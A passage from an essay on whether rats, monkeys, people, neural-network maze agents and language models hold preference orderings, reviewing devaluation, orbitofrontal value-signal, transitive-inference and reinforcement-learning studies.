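| A value for pressing | Nothing, for the same reason | Continues |
| Which food pressing brings, and how good that food is | The food's value falls | Drops |

The rats that stopped must have known which food the lever brought. But they didn't need to rank all foods, since separating food worth having from food to avoid would be enough. A rat that keeps pressing may still be consulting a value. It may have stored a value for pressing itself, which stays out of date until the rat presses again and gets a bad result. Devaluation therefore tests whether an animal represents the outcome of its action, not whether it uses values.

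In 1982 Adams varied the amount of training. Rats that had made 100 rewarded presses pressed less after devaluation. Rats that had made 500 rewarded presses kept pressing about as much as before, although they no longer wanted the pellets. After long training, pressing was controlled by either a trained response or an old value for pressing that the illness hadn't changed. An observer would therefore infer a different ranking from these rats' lever presses than from their response to a dish of pellets.

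Researchers have found this effect of training hard to reproduce in people. In *A specific role for posterior dorsolateral striatum in human habit learning*, Tricomi, Balleine and O'Doherty (2009) trained volunteers to press buttons for snacks, then let them eat one snack until they were tired of it. Volunteers with one day of training then pressed less for that snack, but those with three days did not. De Wit, Kindt and colleagues (2018), in *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits*, reported five failed attempts to produce habits through extra training, including two attempts to repeat the snack experiment. *Determining the effects of training duration on the behavioral expression of habitual control in humans* (Pool, Gera and colleagues, 2022) describes a later joint experiment by four laboratories, which also found no overall effect of longer training.

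People may keep representing outcomes however much they practise, or they may form habits and override them when they have time to think. Hardwick, Forrence and colleagues (2019) found evidence for the second possibility in *Time-dependent competition between goal-directed and habitual response preparation*. Their volunteers practised for days which key to press for each symbol, then learned different keys for some of the symbols. When they had to answer very fast, they often pressed the old key, but with a little more time they pressed the new one. The experiment changed which key was correct, not how much anyone wanted an outcome, so it is only indirect evidence about devaluation. But it suggests that the same person can choose by habit or by knowing which response is now correct, depending on how much time they have.

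### A value signal in monkeys

A rat could pass the devaluation test without being able to place two different foods on one scale. Neuroscientists have looked for such a scale in the orbitofrontal cortex, a region at the front of the brain just above the eyes. *Orbitofrontal Cortex and the Computation of Subjective Value* (Padoa-Schioppa and Cai, 2011) reviews the best-known experiment, by Padoa-Schioppa and Assad (2006), in which monkeys chose between two juices in varying amounts. If a monkey is indifferent between one drop of grape juice and three drops of apple juice, the experimenter can count each drop of grape as three drops of apple and express every offer in drops of apple.

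The activity of many neurons followed these values. Some tracked the value of one juice on offer, some tracked the value of whichever juice the monkey chose, and others indicated only which juice it chose. The activity did not depend on which side a juice appeared or which way the monkey had to move its eyes to get it. The cells therefore responded to goods rather than movements, whereas the weights of a policy belong to actions.

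In a later study, Padoa-Schioppa and Assad found that the neurons tracking one juice responded the same way whatever the alternative was. Padoa-Schioppa and Cai connect this with transitivity. If each option keeps the same value in every comparison, and the animal always takes the higher value, its choices can't form a cycle. This would explain why monkeys usually choose transitively, if their choices depend on these neurons. The learner with three weights also chooses transitively, but without any signal of this kind.

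To find out whether the signal affects choice, experimenters have altered it. *Values encoded in orbitofrontal cortex are causally related to economic choices (2020)* reports that a low electric current in the region raised the value of individual offers and biased monkeys' choices predictably, while a high current made their choices more variable. The bias depended on the range of values on offer, which may be because these neurons adapt by spreading their firing over whatever range the monkey is currently offered. Suppose 20 extra spikes a second cover values from 0 to 4 for one juice and from 0 to 10 for another. A current that adds two spikes a second to both groups of cells then adds 0.4 to the first juice's value and 1 to the second's, so the monkey should shift towards the second. It's hard to see why a current that merely distracted the monkey would produce a bias that depends on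 the range in this way.

Ballesta, Shi and Padoa-Schioppa (2022), in *Orbitofrontal cortex contributes to the comparison of values underlying economic choices*, used much weaker currents and showed the two offers one after the other. Apart from a small term for the order of the offers, they described the choices by

$$P(\text{choose } B) = \Phi\!\left(\eta\,\ln\frac{q_B}{\rho\,q_A}\right)$$

where *q*_A and *q*_B are the amounts of the two juices, *ρ* is the number of drops of B worth one drop of A, *η* measures how reliably the monkey picks the better offer, and Φ is the cumulative normal curve. This is a score model, with the normal curve in place of the logit. Suppose *ρ* is 2 and the monkey can have three drops of B or one of A. With *η* at 4 it takes B 95% of the time, and with *η* at 2 only 79% of the time.

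The weak current lowered *η* when it came during the second offer but not during the first, and it left *ρ* unchanged. Because the monkey can compare the offers only once it has seen both, Ballesta and colleagues conclude that the current disturbed the comparison without altering the values. They also found no sign that the monkeys had lost interest or fallen back on repeating their last choice.

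These experiments are the best interventional evidence so far of an encoded preference ordering in the decision phase. A measurable variable tracks how highly the monkey ranks an option, and altering that variable changes what the monkey chooses.

### Silencing the same region

If choices depend on this region, switching it off should disrupt them. In *Medial orbitofrontal inactivation does not affect economic choice* (2018), Gardner, Conroy and colleagues gave six rats a version of the monkeys' task, with symbols on two touchscreens showing the flavour and number of food pellets on offer. The rats carried a protein that lets light silence neurons, and on half the trials a laser silenced the medial part of the region during the choice. On average, one pellet of the preferred flavour was worth about 1.65 of the other, with or without the laser. The experiment could have detected a change of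 about a tenth. The laser didn't make the rats' choices more variable either.

Gardner and colleagues also applied a strict test of consistency. If one banana pellet is worth two bacon pellets, and one bacon pellet is worth 1.5 grain pellets, then one banana pellet should be worth three grain pellets. The rats' choices came close to following this multiplication rule, whether or not the region was silenced. The laser did work, because it made the same rats give up sooner on a lever that required more and more presses for each pellet. In an earlier experiment, silencing the lateral part of the region abolished the effect of devaluation on how rats responded to cues for food, but did not change their choices between pellets.

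Gardner and colleagues suggest that several brain circuits can support such choices in parallel, and that the orbitofrontal cortex may matter most when a choice is new. Their rats had encountered all 15 pairs of six flavours during training and testing. With that much practice, a rat might not need to compare values. A learner with a separate weight for each offer would also learn to follow the multiplication rule. Its average learning step is zero when two offers are equally rewarding, so it ends up indifferent at the ratio set by the reward scale used during learning. Silencing the orbitofrontal cortex the first time a rat encounters a pair would better test whether the rat compares values.

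Other laboratories found large effects in rodents. Gore, Hernandez and colleagues (2023), in *Orbitofrontal cortex control of striatum leads economic decision-making*, had rats choose between different amounts of blackcurrant and lemon water. Silencing part of the orbitofrontal cortex made the rats less likely to take the larger amount, and their flavour preferences on those trials no longer correlated with their usual ones. But when the experimenters showed only one cue at a time, the rats still responded faster to cues for larger rewards, so they retained some knowledge of what each cue was worth but had trouble using it to choose. Kuwabara, Kang and colleagues, in *Neural mechanisms of economic choices in mice*, report that silencing a neighbouring area greatly disrupted choices between juices. According to Ballesta and colleagues, the mice fell back on habits such as licking on the same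 side or taking the same juice as last time.

Nobody has fully explained why these results conflict. The experiments differed in the exact area silenced, the method and the amount of practice. Results in rats may also not apply to monkeys. Gore and colleagues found that the activity of rats' orbitofrontal neurons depended mainly on which side an offer was on, but Padoa-Schioppa and Assad did not see this in monkeys. Padoa-Schioppa and Cai warn that the regions may not correspond in the two species.

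Studies of people with brain damage give some support to the monkey results. Camille and colleagues, whose study Padoa-Schioppa and Cai review, found that patients with damage to the orbitofrontal cortex violated transitivity more often than healthy people when choosing between combinations of foods. But Barack (2025) points out in *Theory Change in Cognitive Neurobiology* that monkeys with such damage can still learn which objects bring food and remember what they learned before. They typically lose the response to devaluation, so after eating their fill of a favourite food, they keep choosing the object that stands for it.

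Barack describes an experiment by Murray and colleagues that separates two steps in this response. Shutting down the rear of the region's central part reduced the effect of devaluation if done before the monkeys ate their fill, but not afterwards. Shutting down the front of the central part had an effect only if done afterwards. Murray and colleagues infer that monkeys need the rear to update a food's value and the front to retrieve that value when they choose. A monkey without either can presumably rely on preferences stored elsewhere, which would work well enough as long as nothing changes.

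### Hayden and Niv's objections

Hayden and Niv think the brain can compute values when it has to, but usually chooses without doing so. By "value" they mean a single number for each good, on a scale that covers all goods and doesn't depend on the alternatives. One of their objections is that a brain signal that rises and falls with value may represent something else, since a better offer also attracts more attention, makes the animal move more vigorously and surprises it more. Because experimenters infer values from choices, anything that influences choices will be correlated with the inferred values.

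A neuron that only identifies options might look like one that encodes value. Suppose a neuron responds to three juices at three random levels. The levels can fall in six possible orders, and in two of them the response rises or falls steadily with the animal's preference, so a third of such neurons would seem to encode value. This mistake is less likely when the experimenter also varies the amounts. With five amounts of one juice, only one random order in 60 would rise or fall steadily with the amount.

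Hayden and Niv propose a stricter test. If neurons encode value on a common scale, two offers of 0.05 ml of juice shown together should produce the same response as one offer of 0.10 ml, even if the animal has never seen the combination before. They knew of no experiment that had tested this. They also want evidence that the signal stays the same when an experimenter changes which option someone picks without changing what the options are worth, for example by drawing attention to one of them. In brain-imaging studies so far, the signal has changed along with the preference.

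Hayden and Niv also dispute that the signal is independent of the alternatives. In an early study by Tremblay and Schultz, neurons responded weakly to a food when the other food was better, and strongly to the same food when the other was worse. To Hayden and Niv, this looks like the result of a comparison rather than an input to one. Padoa-Schioppa and Cai attribute it to neurons adapting to the range of values. The speed of the change favours adaptation, since full adaptation seems to take 10 to 20 trials, whereas the result of a comparison should change completely as soon as the alternative does.

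The stimulation experiments partly answer the objection about correlation by showing that activity in the region affects choice. They don't show that the activity has all the properties of a common scale, and they involved monkeys choosing between juices over many hundreds of trials. Hayden and Niv's other arguments concern how widely such a scale applies.

People can often choose by a shortcut, or heuristic, without giving any option an overall value. With the "priority heuristic", a person compares options on the most important feature and moves to the next only if the difference is too small to matter. For example, someone looking for a flat might take the cheaper one if the rents differ by at least 100, and otherwise take the larger one.

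| Flat | Rent | Size in square metres |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1,000 | 70 |
| B | 1,060 | 80 |
| C | 1,120 | 90 |

She takes B over A and C over B, because each is larger and costs only 60 more. But she takes A over C, which costs 120 more. If the rents were 1,000, 1,150 and 1,300, she would always pick the cheaper flat under the same rule, and her choices would fit a ranking. Whether a heuristic produces consistent choices can therefore depend on which options are available.

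Hayden and Niv also point out that a single inner scale should give the same order however the experimenter measures it. Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic found that the order often depends on the method. For example, many people would choose a 90% chance of winning $10 over a 10% chance of winning $90, but ask for more money to sell the second bet. Lichtenstein and Slovic concluded that people construct their preferences when someone asks for them. Inner values could still explain the reversal if the value of a bet changes with the question. But values that can change with every detail of the situation fit any choice, just as a ranking does when the observer describes the options too finely.

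### Sripada's replies

Sripada accepts that heuristics, unstable preferences and several competing systems exist, but denies that they count against value as a common currency. On unstable preferences, he distinguishes a mathematical utility function from the mechanism that produces choices. No utility function can summarise inconsistent choices, but the chooser may still have an inner scale, because the process that places options on it may be sensitive to context.

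Sripada's example is the "similarity effect". Employers are evenly divided between candidate A, who has the better personality, and candidate B, who has the better work ethic. Adding a third candidate, C, who is much like A, takes support from A and hardly any from B. Sripada favours a model called multi-attribute decision field theory, in which the employer's attention moves at random between the two qualities. Each time, the candidates gain or lose points according to how they compare on that quality, until one has enough points to win. B alone gains when attention is on work ethic, while A and C share the advantage when it is on personality. In a simplified version, support changes from 50% each for A and B to about 50% for B and 25% each for A and C.

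The reply works as a defence because it shows that a chooser can have an inner scale and still choose inconsistently, but it's weaker as evidence that the scale exists. An employer who picked one quality at random and hired the candidate who was best on it would show the same effect without adding anything up. And if a scale doesn't guarantee consistency, something further must explain why choices are ever consistent, such as values that stay the same whatever the alternatives are.

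Sripada says that people who use heuristics first select a shortcut and then apply it. He cites work by Lieder and Griffiths, who modelled people as learning how well each strategy works in each kind of problem, after allowing for the time it takes. Their model predicted people's choice of strategy better than three simpler models. Sripada concedes that when applying the shortcut, people don't choose by the overall value of the options. This concession matters more here than his reply does. A shopper who has learned from experience that buying the cheapest detergent works well has a value for that rule, but she need not have one for any detergent.

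Sripada treats competing systems in a similar way. Suppose one system in the brain calculates that A is worth 12 and B is worth 4, while another, trained by policy gradients, simply recommends B. The values can't be compared with the recommendation. Sripada suggests that the brain instead chooses which system to follow, based on how accurate, fast and demanding each has been. In experiments by Kool, Gershman and Cushman, people planned more carefully when more money was at stake, but only in tasks where planning improved their results. A fixed rule of thinking harder for larger rewards would not produce this pattern.

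The rats that had pressed the lever 500 times may be an example of such competition, with a trained response controlling their behavior at the lever and the new dislike controlling it at the food dish. However, assigning a value to each system wouldn't rank the foods. Selection by outcomes could also have trained the brain to give control to different systems in different situations, without consulting a scale at the time. Sripada cites evidence that models with numerical values fit better than simple alternatives, but he calls the overall evidence "certainly not decisive".

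### What learning leaves behind

Some of the evidence in this debate is about how animals and people learn, and it doesn't settle what they consult when they choose. In Coddington, Lindo and Dudman's *Mesolimbic dopamine adapts the rate of learning from action*, for example, a policy learner fitted the behavior of nine mice better than a value learner did. But the mice had no options to choose between. With their heads held still, they learned that a cue came shortly before a drop of sweetened water, and the experimenters tracked their face and body movements as they got better at collecting it.

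Many neuroscientists think that bursts of dopamine signal the difference between the reward an animal expected and the one it got, which a value learner uses to correct its predictions. Coddington and colleagues found that mice with different dopamine responses to their first rewards later behaved differently, but did not differ in signs of having learned a value for the cue. When they altered dopamine directly, the results fitted a model in which dopamine sets how fast the policy changes. This is good evidence about the learning phase, but a monkey that learned its movements in the same way could still compare the values of two juices.

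The evidence about what people store when they learn is more mixed. Hayden and Niv cite an experiment by Palminteri and colleagues in which people learned about one pair of options that brought rewards and another pair that brought losses. Suppose the rewarding options gain 0.75 and 0.25 on average, and the others lose 0.25 and 0.75. When people later chose between the worse rewarding option and the better losing one, they tended to choose the losing one. They had learned to favour it within its own pair, as a policy learner would. But a value learner that measured each result against the average for its pair would make the same choice, because the worse rewarding option is 0.25 below its pair's average and the better losing option is 0.25 above its own. The result is therefore evidence against a single scale of value for all the options, but not against stored values in general.

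Miller, Shenhav and Ludvig (2019), in *Habits without values*, go further and propose that habits don't depend on results at all. In their model, an action becomes more habitual each time the animal performs it. The strength of a habit follows Cross's learning rule with the reward fixed at 1, whatever the outcome. Repetition alone can't favour the better action, because it strengthens good and bad choices equally. A separate goal-directed system, which considers outcomes, makes most of the early choices, and repeating those choices builds the habit. With a step size of 0.01, a habit that starts at zero reaches 63% of its full strength after 100 presses and over 99% after 500. These figures are illustrative, but they show how a rat could go from choosing by outcomes to pressing out of habit between Adams's two amounts of training.

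An animal whose habits formed like this would resemble the second kitchen machine, with its copied table. It could choose consistently because it once consulted values, although it no longer does. Researchers recording from its brain after long training might then find no values in use, even though they would have found them earlier.

Collins (2025) found signs of such a process in people. *A habit and working memory model as an alternative account of human reward-based learning* reanalyses seven data sets from 594 people, who learned by trial and error which key went with each picture. A combination of two processes fitted the data better than the usual account, in which people gradually adjust a value for each key. One is working memory, which is fast and accurate but holds only a few pictures at a time. The other is a slow, habit-like strengthening of the link between a picture and the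 key a person pressed, which hardly depends on whether the key was right. This helps explain why people with many pictures to learn were poor at avoiding mistakes they had already made.

Each picture in these experiments had one correct key, so participants didn't have to weigh one good against another, and the finding concerns learning more than choice. But it shows how easily an observer can mistake other processes for value learning. If working memory leads someone to press the right key 80% of the time, a habit of repeating past presses, correct or not, will also come to favour the right key.

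## Does training on some choices produce an order over others?

The rats in the touchscreen experiment had already seen all 15 pairs of the six flavours, so past results could have shaped each choice separately. This can't happen with a pair that a learner has never faced, because it has never been rewarded for choosing either option over the other. If its choice still fits the same ranking as its other choices, the reason must lie partly in how it learns.

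A learner with a separate weight for each pair can only guess when given a pair it hasn't been trained on, while one that keeps a number for each option can apply what it has learned from other pairs. Psychologists have used this difference to test children and animals since the 1970s.

### Testing B against D

In a typical experiment on transitive inference, an animal sees two of five pictures, A to E, at a time and gets food for choosing A over B, B over C, C over D or D over E. The animal practises only these four pairs until it usually gets them right, and then the experimenter shows it B and D.

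The task needs five pictures because with only three, A, B and C, choosing A always brings food and choosing C never does, so an animal could pick A over C without connecting either to B. *Comparative Cognition Research Demonstrates the Similarity between Humans and Other Animals* traces the solution to Bryant and Trabasso, who taught children about rods of different lengths. Jean Piaget had thought that children couldn't make such inferences before the age of about seven. Bryant and Trabasso suspected that younger children were just forgetting what they had been told, so they trained them thoroughly on four pairs. They then avoided the two end rods by testing the children on B and D, each of which is right in one practised pair and wrong in another.

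Researchers have since tested monkeys, rats, fish and wasps on versions of the task. *Transitive reasoning in the adult domestic hen in a six-term series task* reports that adult hens can make the inference, and that their results resemble earlier ones from pigeons and birds of the crow family.

### Reward history or an ordered list?

An animal could choose B over D just because choosing B has led to food more reliably. Suppose that partway through training it picks A over B and D over E 90% of the time, but still guesses between B and C and between C and D. In 100 trials with each pair, it picks B 60 times and gets food on 50 of them, or 83%. It picks D 140 times and gets food on 90 of them, or 64%. An animal that stores each picture's success rate will prefer B, but one that stores the total food from each picture will prefer D, so this explanation depends on what the animal remembers.

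Alternatively, the animal may build an ordered list and learn each picture's place in it. Jensen, Alkan and colleagues (2017) tested the two explanations against each other in *Transitive inference in humans and rhesus macaques after massed training*. They first showed monkeys and people only pictures F and G, with F as the right answer, and then taught them a list of seven pictures in which F comes second to last. If reward history determined their choices, the many rewards for choosing F should have interfered with learning the list. This didn't happen in monkeys, which learned to expect that new pictures would beat F. People, who were new to the task, favoured F over new pictures at first but soon stopped.

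This is good evidence against a simple tally of past rewards but weaker evidence for a list, because the monkeys had completed many sessions. If the picture from the opening block always ranked near the bottom, ordinary reinforcement could have taught them to prefer whatever was new. The hen results are also mixed, since a purely associative model couldn't explain some hens' choices and the strategy seemed to vary between birds.

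Both explanations give each picture a number or a place, so both imply more than a table of pairs. Humans and animals are more accurate when the pictures are further apart in the order, which psychologists call the symbolic distance effect. This is evidence against a third explanation, in which an animal doesn't give the pictures places but links the pairs when it chooses, reasoning that B beats C and C beats D. Linking should make pictures that are further apart harder to compare, since they need more links.

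Some animals may rank items even when the feedback follows no order. Cheng and Lippl (2026), in *A mathematical theory of balancing relational generalization and memorization*, cite an experiment by Jin and colleagues in which animals came to rank items although the feedback on each trial was random. If the animals had formed a separate random habit for each pair, their choices among five or more items would rarely fit a ranking.

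### Why a simple network generalises

Lippl, Kay and colleagues (2024), in *A mathematical theory of relational generalization in transitive inference*, showed mathematically that many simple learning models choose B over D without any built-in rule of transitivity. In Cheng and Lippl's version of the theory, the network's output for items *j* and *k* is

$$f(j,k) = r_j - r_k + t_{jk}$$

and the network chooses *j* if the output is positive. Here *r* is a rank that the network learns for each item, and *t* is an entry for one particular pair. Training sets the output to 1 for each practised pair. A pair that the network has never practised has no entry, so the ranks alone decide it.

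How much the network relies on ranks depends on how it represents the pairs. A network that represents each item separately can learn only ranks, while one that represents every pair as a single unit, sharing nothing with other pairs, can learn only a separate entry for each pair, like the learner with three weights. Lippl and colleagues measure this with a "conjunctivity factor" *α*, which runs from 0 for fully separate items to 1 for fully fused pairs. Typical networks with one hidden layer have values between 0 and about 0.3.

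With *α* at 0, the result follows directly from the training. A must rank 1 above B, B must rank 1 above C, and so on, which puts B 2 above D. With *α* above 0, the network could also fit all four practised pairs with entries alone and leave every rank at zero. It doesn't, because learning that starts from zero tends to find the smallest weights that fit. More precisely, it minimises

$$\frac{2}{1-\alpha}\sum_j r_j^2 + \frac{1}{\alpha}\sum_{j<k} t_{jk}^2$$

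Since the weights are squared, sharing the work between ranks and entries keeps this total lower than leaving all of it to the entries. Solving the problem for five items gives these ranks:

| *α* | A | B | C | D | E | Output for B against D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 | −1 | −2 | 2 |
| 0.15 | 1.08 | 0.46 | 0 | −0.46 | −1.08 | 0.92 |
| 0.5 | 0.36 | 0.09 | 0 | −0.09 | −0.36 | 0.18 |
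| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The preference for B over D weakens as *α* rises but disappears only when *α* reaches 1. The ranks also produce the distance effect. With *α* at 0.15, the output is 0.92 for B against D and 1.54 for A against D. Ferrera, Lippl and colleagues (2026), in *Transitive reasoning as linear classification*, obtained both results with ordinary least-squares estimation, which also assumes nothing about order.

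These models are told the right answer during training, whereas an animal learns only whether its own choice brought food. The difference matters little here, because one picture in each pair always brings food and the other never does, so the animal can work out the right answer from either result.

The theory is stricter in assuming that all the items are equally unlike one another and that the network's representation of them stays fixed while it learns. Lippl and colleagues found that networks often do badly on this task when they change their representations during training, although such changes improve generalisation on many other tasks. But other failures and successes may depend on the details of the network. *Emergent neural dynamics and geometry for generalization in a transitive inference task* describes neural networks that generalised perfectly using several different solutions.

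Where the theory applies, training on results produces an encoded ordering. Raising B's rank would make the network more likely to choose B in every pair that includes it, so the network passes the intervention test that the fruit program failed. With *α* at 0.15, the network also stores something like the fruit program's table. B's rank contributes 0.46 of the network's output for B against C, and an entry for that pair contributes the other 0.54.

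The table entries matter when the results don't fit a ranking. Cheng and Lippl trained models on nine ranked items, except that the sixth item beats the fourth, so the fourth, fifth and sixth form a cycle. A model with only ranks gives those three items the same rank and gets the cycle wrong, but handles all the other items correctly. If a model has only entries, it learns the cycle but can't generalise.

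A model with both can learn the cycle and still generalise, but the exception distorts its ranks, lowering those of items before the cycle and raising those of items after it. If *α* is high enough, the model prefers the seventh item to the third, although neither is in the cycle. Small language models that Cheng and Lippl fine-tuned on similar lists made some of the same mistakes. A single cycle in the payoffs can therefore affect choices between options outside it, which couldn't happen to a learner with a separate weight for each pair.

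### Choosing between objects in a maze

In a transitive inference experiment, the learner practises choosing between two items during training. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, instead trained agents on one object at a time and then tested how they chose between two.

Each agent was a neural network that received an image of a small maze and could move up, down, left or right. The agent gained 1 point for reaching the object and lost 0.1 points for each step that didn't reach it. An episode ended when the agent reached the object or after 200 steps. The agents learned by proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a policy-gradient method that limits how much the policy can change in one update. Each stage of training lasted three million steps and used a new maze for each episode.

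The training objects came in three colours (black, red and blue) and four shapes (cross, plus, diamond and ring). Brown and Young trained 12 agents on one object each. They then gave copies of each agent a second stage of training on one of eight red or black objects, which produced another 96 agents. None of these 108 agents had ever seen two objects in the same maze.

For the tests, Brown and Young added green as a colour and the circle and hollow diamond as shapes, making 24 objects and 276 possible pairs. They ran each agent through 100 mazes for every pair, or 27,600 episodes, and recorded which object it reached first, if any.

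They used Elo ratings, the method that ranks chess players, to test whether the results fitted a score model. They fitted a score for each object to three-quarters of an agent's pairs, then used the scores to predict which object the agent would favour in the rest. The predictions were right 89.73% of the time on average, compared with the 50% expected if an agent's preference in each pair were independent of the others.

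This figure covers 297 agents, including those from further experiments in which some mazes also contained a second, worthless object. Those agents had practised choosing between objects, but in at most two of the 276 pairs. The figure excludes pairs in which the agent was nearly indifferent. Even so, the agents' choices were much more orderly than their training required.

About one prediction in ten was wrong, and chance may account for some of the errors. Many agents ignored most objects, so some of the 100 episodes for a pair ended without a choice. Suppose an agent has no preference between two objects and reaches one or the other in only 20 episodes. It will reach each exactly 10 times in about 18% of such tests. In the other 82%, the difference is large enough to count as a clear preference, but no score can reliably predict its direction. The remaining errors could come from real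 cycles or from objects that look different to the agent when another object is nearby. Several hundred more episodes for the mispredicted pairs would help separate these causes.

### How earlier goals affect later choices

Training an agent to find a red cross leaves open whether the goal is "red things", "crosses" or only "red crosses". Brown and Young found that shape usually mattered more than colour. The agent they trained on a red cross strongly favoured crosses over red objects. But an agent trained on a red diamond favoured red objects and only weakly favoured diamonds. Crosses had the strongest effect of any feature, and black had the weakest, possibly because the maze walls were also black.

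Agents kept preferences from the first stage of training after a second stage. An agent that learned to find blue diamonds and then red crosses still favoured blue objects and diamonds. When the two goals shared a feature, the agent came to value that feature more, and valued the new feature much less than it otherwise would have. For example, an agent that learned to find a red object of another shape before red crosses cared much less about crosses than an agent trained only on red crosses. Reversing the order of two goals could therefore change the agent's preferences if the goals shared a feature, but had little effect if they didn't.

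Brown and Young explain these effects with a model they call "latent policy gradients". It treats the value of an object as the sum of the values of its colour and shape, and describes an agent with 10 numbers instead of the 4.8 million parameters in its network. The model then simulates training by changing those numbers in whatever direction makes the agent more likely to reach its goal. If training continues until the numbers stop changing, each stage with a single object has the effect

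$$\mathbf{w} \leftarrow \mathbf{w} + \frac{1/\tau - v_g}{\lVert S^{T}\phi\rVert^2}\,S^{T}\phi$$

where **w** is the list of 10 numbers, *φ* marks the colour and shape of the goal, *v*_g is the goal's value before the stage, and 1/*τ* is the value at which learning stops. The matrix *S* describes how quickly the agent learns about each feature, and how learning about one feature affects its response to another.

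In a simplified case, all features are equally easy to learn, their values start at zero, and learning stops when the goal is worth 2. Training on a red diamond then gives red and diamond a value of 1 each. A red cross is already worth 1 because it is red, so training next on red crosses adds only 1 more, with red and cross each gaining 0.5.

| Training | Red | Cross | Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
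| Red cross only | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Red diamond only | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Red cross, then red diamond | 1.5 | 1 | 0.5 |

After training on red diamonds and then red crosses, the agent still values diamonds, values red more than before, and has learned only half as much about crosses as about diamonds. If it were offered a blue diamond and a blue cross, it would choose the diamond about 62% of the times that it reached either, even though its latest goal was a cross. If the earlier goal had been a blue diamond, the red cross would have started with a value of zero, and the order of training would have made no difference.

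The matrix *S* accounts for the difference between shapes. If values start at zero, Brown and Young's fitted numbers give a red cross about two-thirds of its value from its shape, but a red diamond only 44%. This matches their finding that one agent mainly sought crosses while the other mainly sought red objects.

A single set of 57 fitted numbers for all 298 agents predicted the favoured object in 87.7% of clear cases. Accuracy fell to 79.0% when Brown and Young looked only at the relative rates for the two objects, ignoring episodes that reached neither. A version that considered only the agent's latest goal scored 77.3% and 71.7% on these two measures. But a version that ignored the order of the two stages scored 87.1% and 78.6%, so order explains only a small part of the differences between agents.

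Brown and Young fitted the model only to agents with one stage of training, but its predictions for agents with two stages were still far better than uniform guesses. This supports the idea that the agents' preferences developed in a regular way, although all the evidence comes from one type of network, one learning method and one kind of maze. Brown and Young also trained each agent only once, so they can't tell how much its preferences would vary if they repeated the same training.

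### Are the scores inside the agent?

Brown and Young calculated the scores from the agents' behaviour, so both the scores and the 10 numbers in the model are so far an as-if ordering.

Shared visual features could produce the order without a stored score for any object. Suppose an agent is strongly drawn to crosses and weakly drawn to red. It will approach a red cross more readily than a blue cross, and a blue cross more readily than a red ring. It can rank objects it has never seen just by responding to their features. Brown and Young's results fit this explanation well. Giving each of the 24 objects its own score describes each agent's choices better than uniform guessing, and giving each of the 10 features a value instead achieves about 88% of that improvement.

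The maze agent needn't compare the two objects either, just as worms could choose consistently between patches of food without comparing them. But the strength of its response to a feature might still count as an encoded ordering, if that strength is a measurable state that controls choices across many pairs.

An experimenter could test this by altering the network. Before the network picks a move, it condenses the picture of the maze into 512 numbers. The experimenter would look for a pattern in these numbers that becomes stronger when the maze contains an object with a higher score. She would then strengthen the pattern for rings.

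| What controls the agent's choices | Effect of the change |
|---|---|
| A separate habit for each pair | One pair changes |
| A score for each object | One ring rises against all 23 other objects |
| A response to each feature | Rings of every colour rise together |

She would also have to check that the agent still reached a single object as easily as before, to rule out that she had only damaged its ability to navigate.

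Brown and Young cite an earlier study by Ulisse Mini and colleagues that took this more direct approach and found what they call "motivational circuits" inside a maze-solving agent. Studying an agent's internals can thus reveal something about its goals, but a circuit that directs an agent towards one goal isn't necessarily a ranking of several. To show that it is a ranking, an experimenter would need to find that the circuit's activity varies with the agent's preferences and affects its choices between goals.

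PPO makes it harder to tell whether the order came from learning without values. It uses a critic's estimates of reward to adjust the policy during training, but the finished agent doesn't use those estimates to choose its moves. In Brown and Young's network, the critic and the policy share the layers that process the picture, so errors in the critic's predictions helped shape the features that the policy uses.

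Removing the critic from a trained agent wouldn't affect its choices, because the policy, which selects moves, doesn't receive the critic's output. A better test would train some agents with separate networks for the critic and the policy, and others with no critic. If these agents' preferences were equally orderly, a learned value estimate couldn't be the source of the order. All of them would still learn from numerical rewards, but the reward is the same for every goal, so it contains no information about how to rank a blue ring against a green cross.

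### A model of the world is not a ranking

A separate argument holds that an agent must represent its surroundings to succeed across enough tasks. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) proves selection theorems about this in terms of regret, the proportion by which an agent's chance of success falls short of the best possible. If an agent's average regret is low over a suitable range of tasks, its choices must reflect accurate predictions about what its actions will do.

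The proof turns predictions into bets. For example, an agent will push a door 100 times, and each push has a 70% chance of opening it. Before starting, the agent must bet on whether the door will open "more than *k*" or "at most *k*" times. The agent should bet on "more than *k*" for every *k* up to 69, and on "at most *k*" from 70 upwards. An observer who sees where the agent changes its bet can infer that it expects the door to open about 70% of the time.

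When one bet is clearly better, the agent must rarely choose the other to keep its regret low. Suppose the better bet wins 80% of the time and the other wins 20%. An agent that makes the wrong bet 10% of the time wins 74% of the time, so its regret is 1 − 0.74/0.80, or 7.5%. To keep its regret below 7.5%, the agent must therefore make the wrong bet less than 10% of the time.

The theorem has two limits. An agent can do well without an accurate model if its goals involve only a single attempt. And as Nayebi points out, no theorem of this kind can show that an agent must distinguish between situations that its goals never test. Similarly, rewards for finding a single object can't by themselves determine which of two new objects an agent should prefer.

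When an agent can observe everything relevant, the theorem also leaves open what form the agent's predictions take. A table with the right bet for each value of *k* would have low regret, and an observer could infer the 70% figure from it just as easily. Nayebi's results for agents that can't observe everything do require the agent's memory to distinguish between past experiences that call for clearly different bets.

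Neither kind of result shows that an agent ranks outcomes. In Nayebi's theorems, the agent is given its goals and only has to know how to achieve them. Two agents could agree that a push opens the door 70% of the time, even if one prefers it open and the other prefers it shut. Conversely, a maze agent might be drawn more strongly to crosses than to rings without being able to predict where its next move will take it.

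The rats that stopped pressing the lever in the devaluation experiment seem to have had both a prediction of which food the lever would deliver and a ranking of foods, and their illness changed only the ranking. If the experimenter had instead made the lever deliver a different food, and let the rats discover this, only their prediction would have changed.

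## Do language models have a preference ordering?

A language model first learns to predict the next piece of text in a large collection of writing. Later training strengthens answers that earn high ratings or solve set tasks. Both stages train the model on particular outputs, so neither writes a ranking of outcomes into it.

The later training often uses a ranking, but that ranking belongs to a separate program. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) describes the usual method. People compare pairs of answers to the same request, engineers fit a score model to these judgements, and PPO, the method that trained the maze agents, makes high-scoring answers more likely. The score model rates answers, not states of the world such as lower poverty, and the finished language model runs without it. But a language model might still rank outcomes it was never trained to compare,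 as the maze agents did with objects.

### Choices between 500 outcomes

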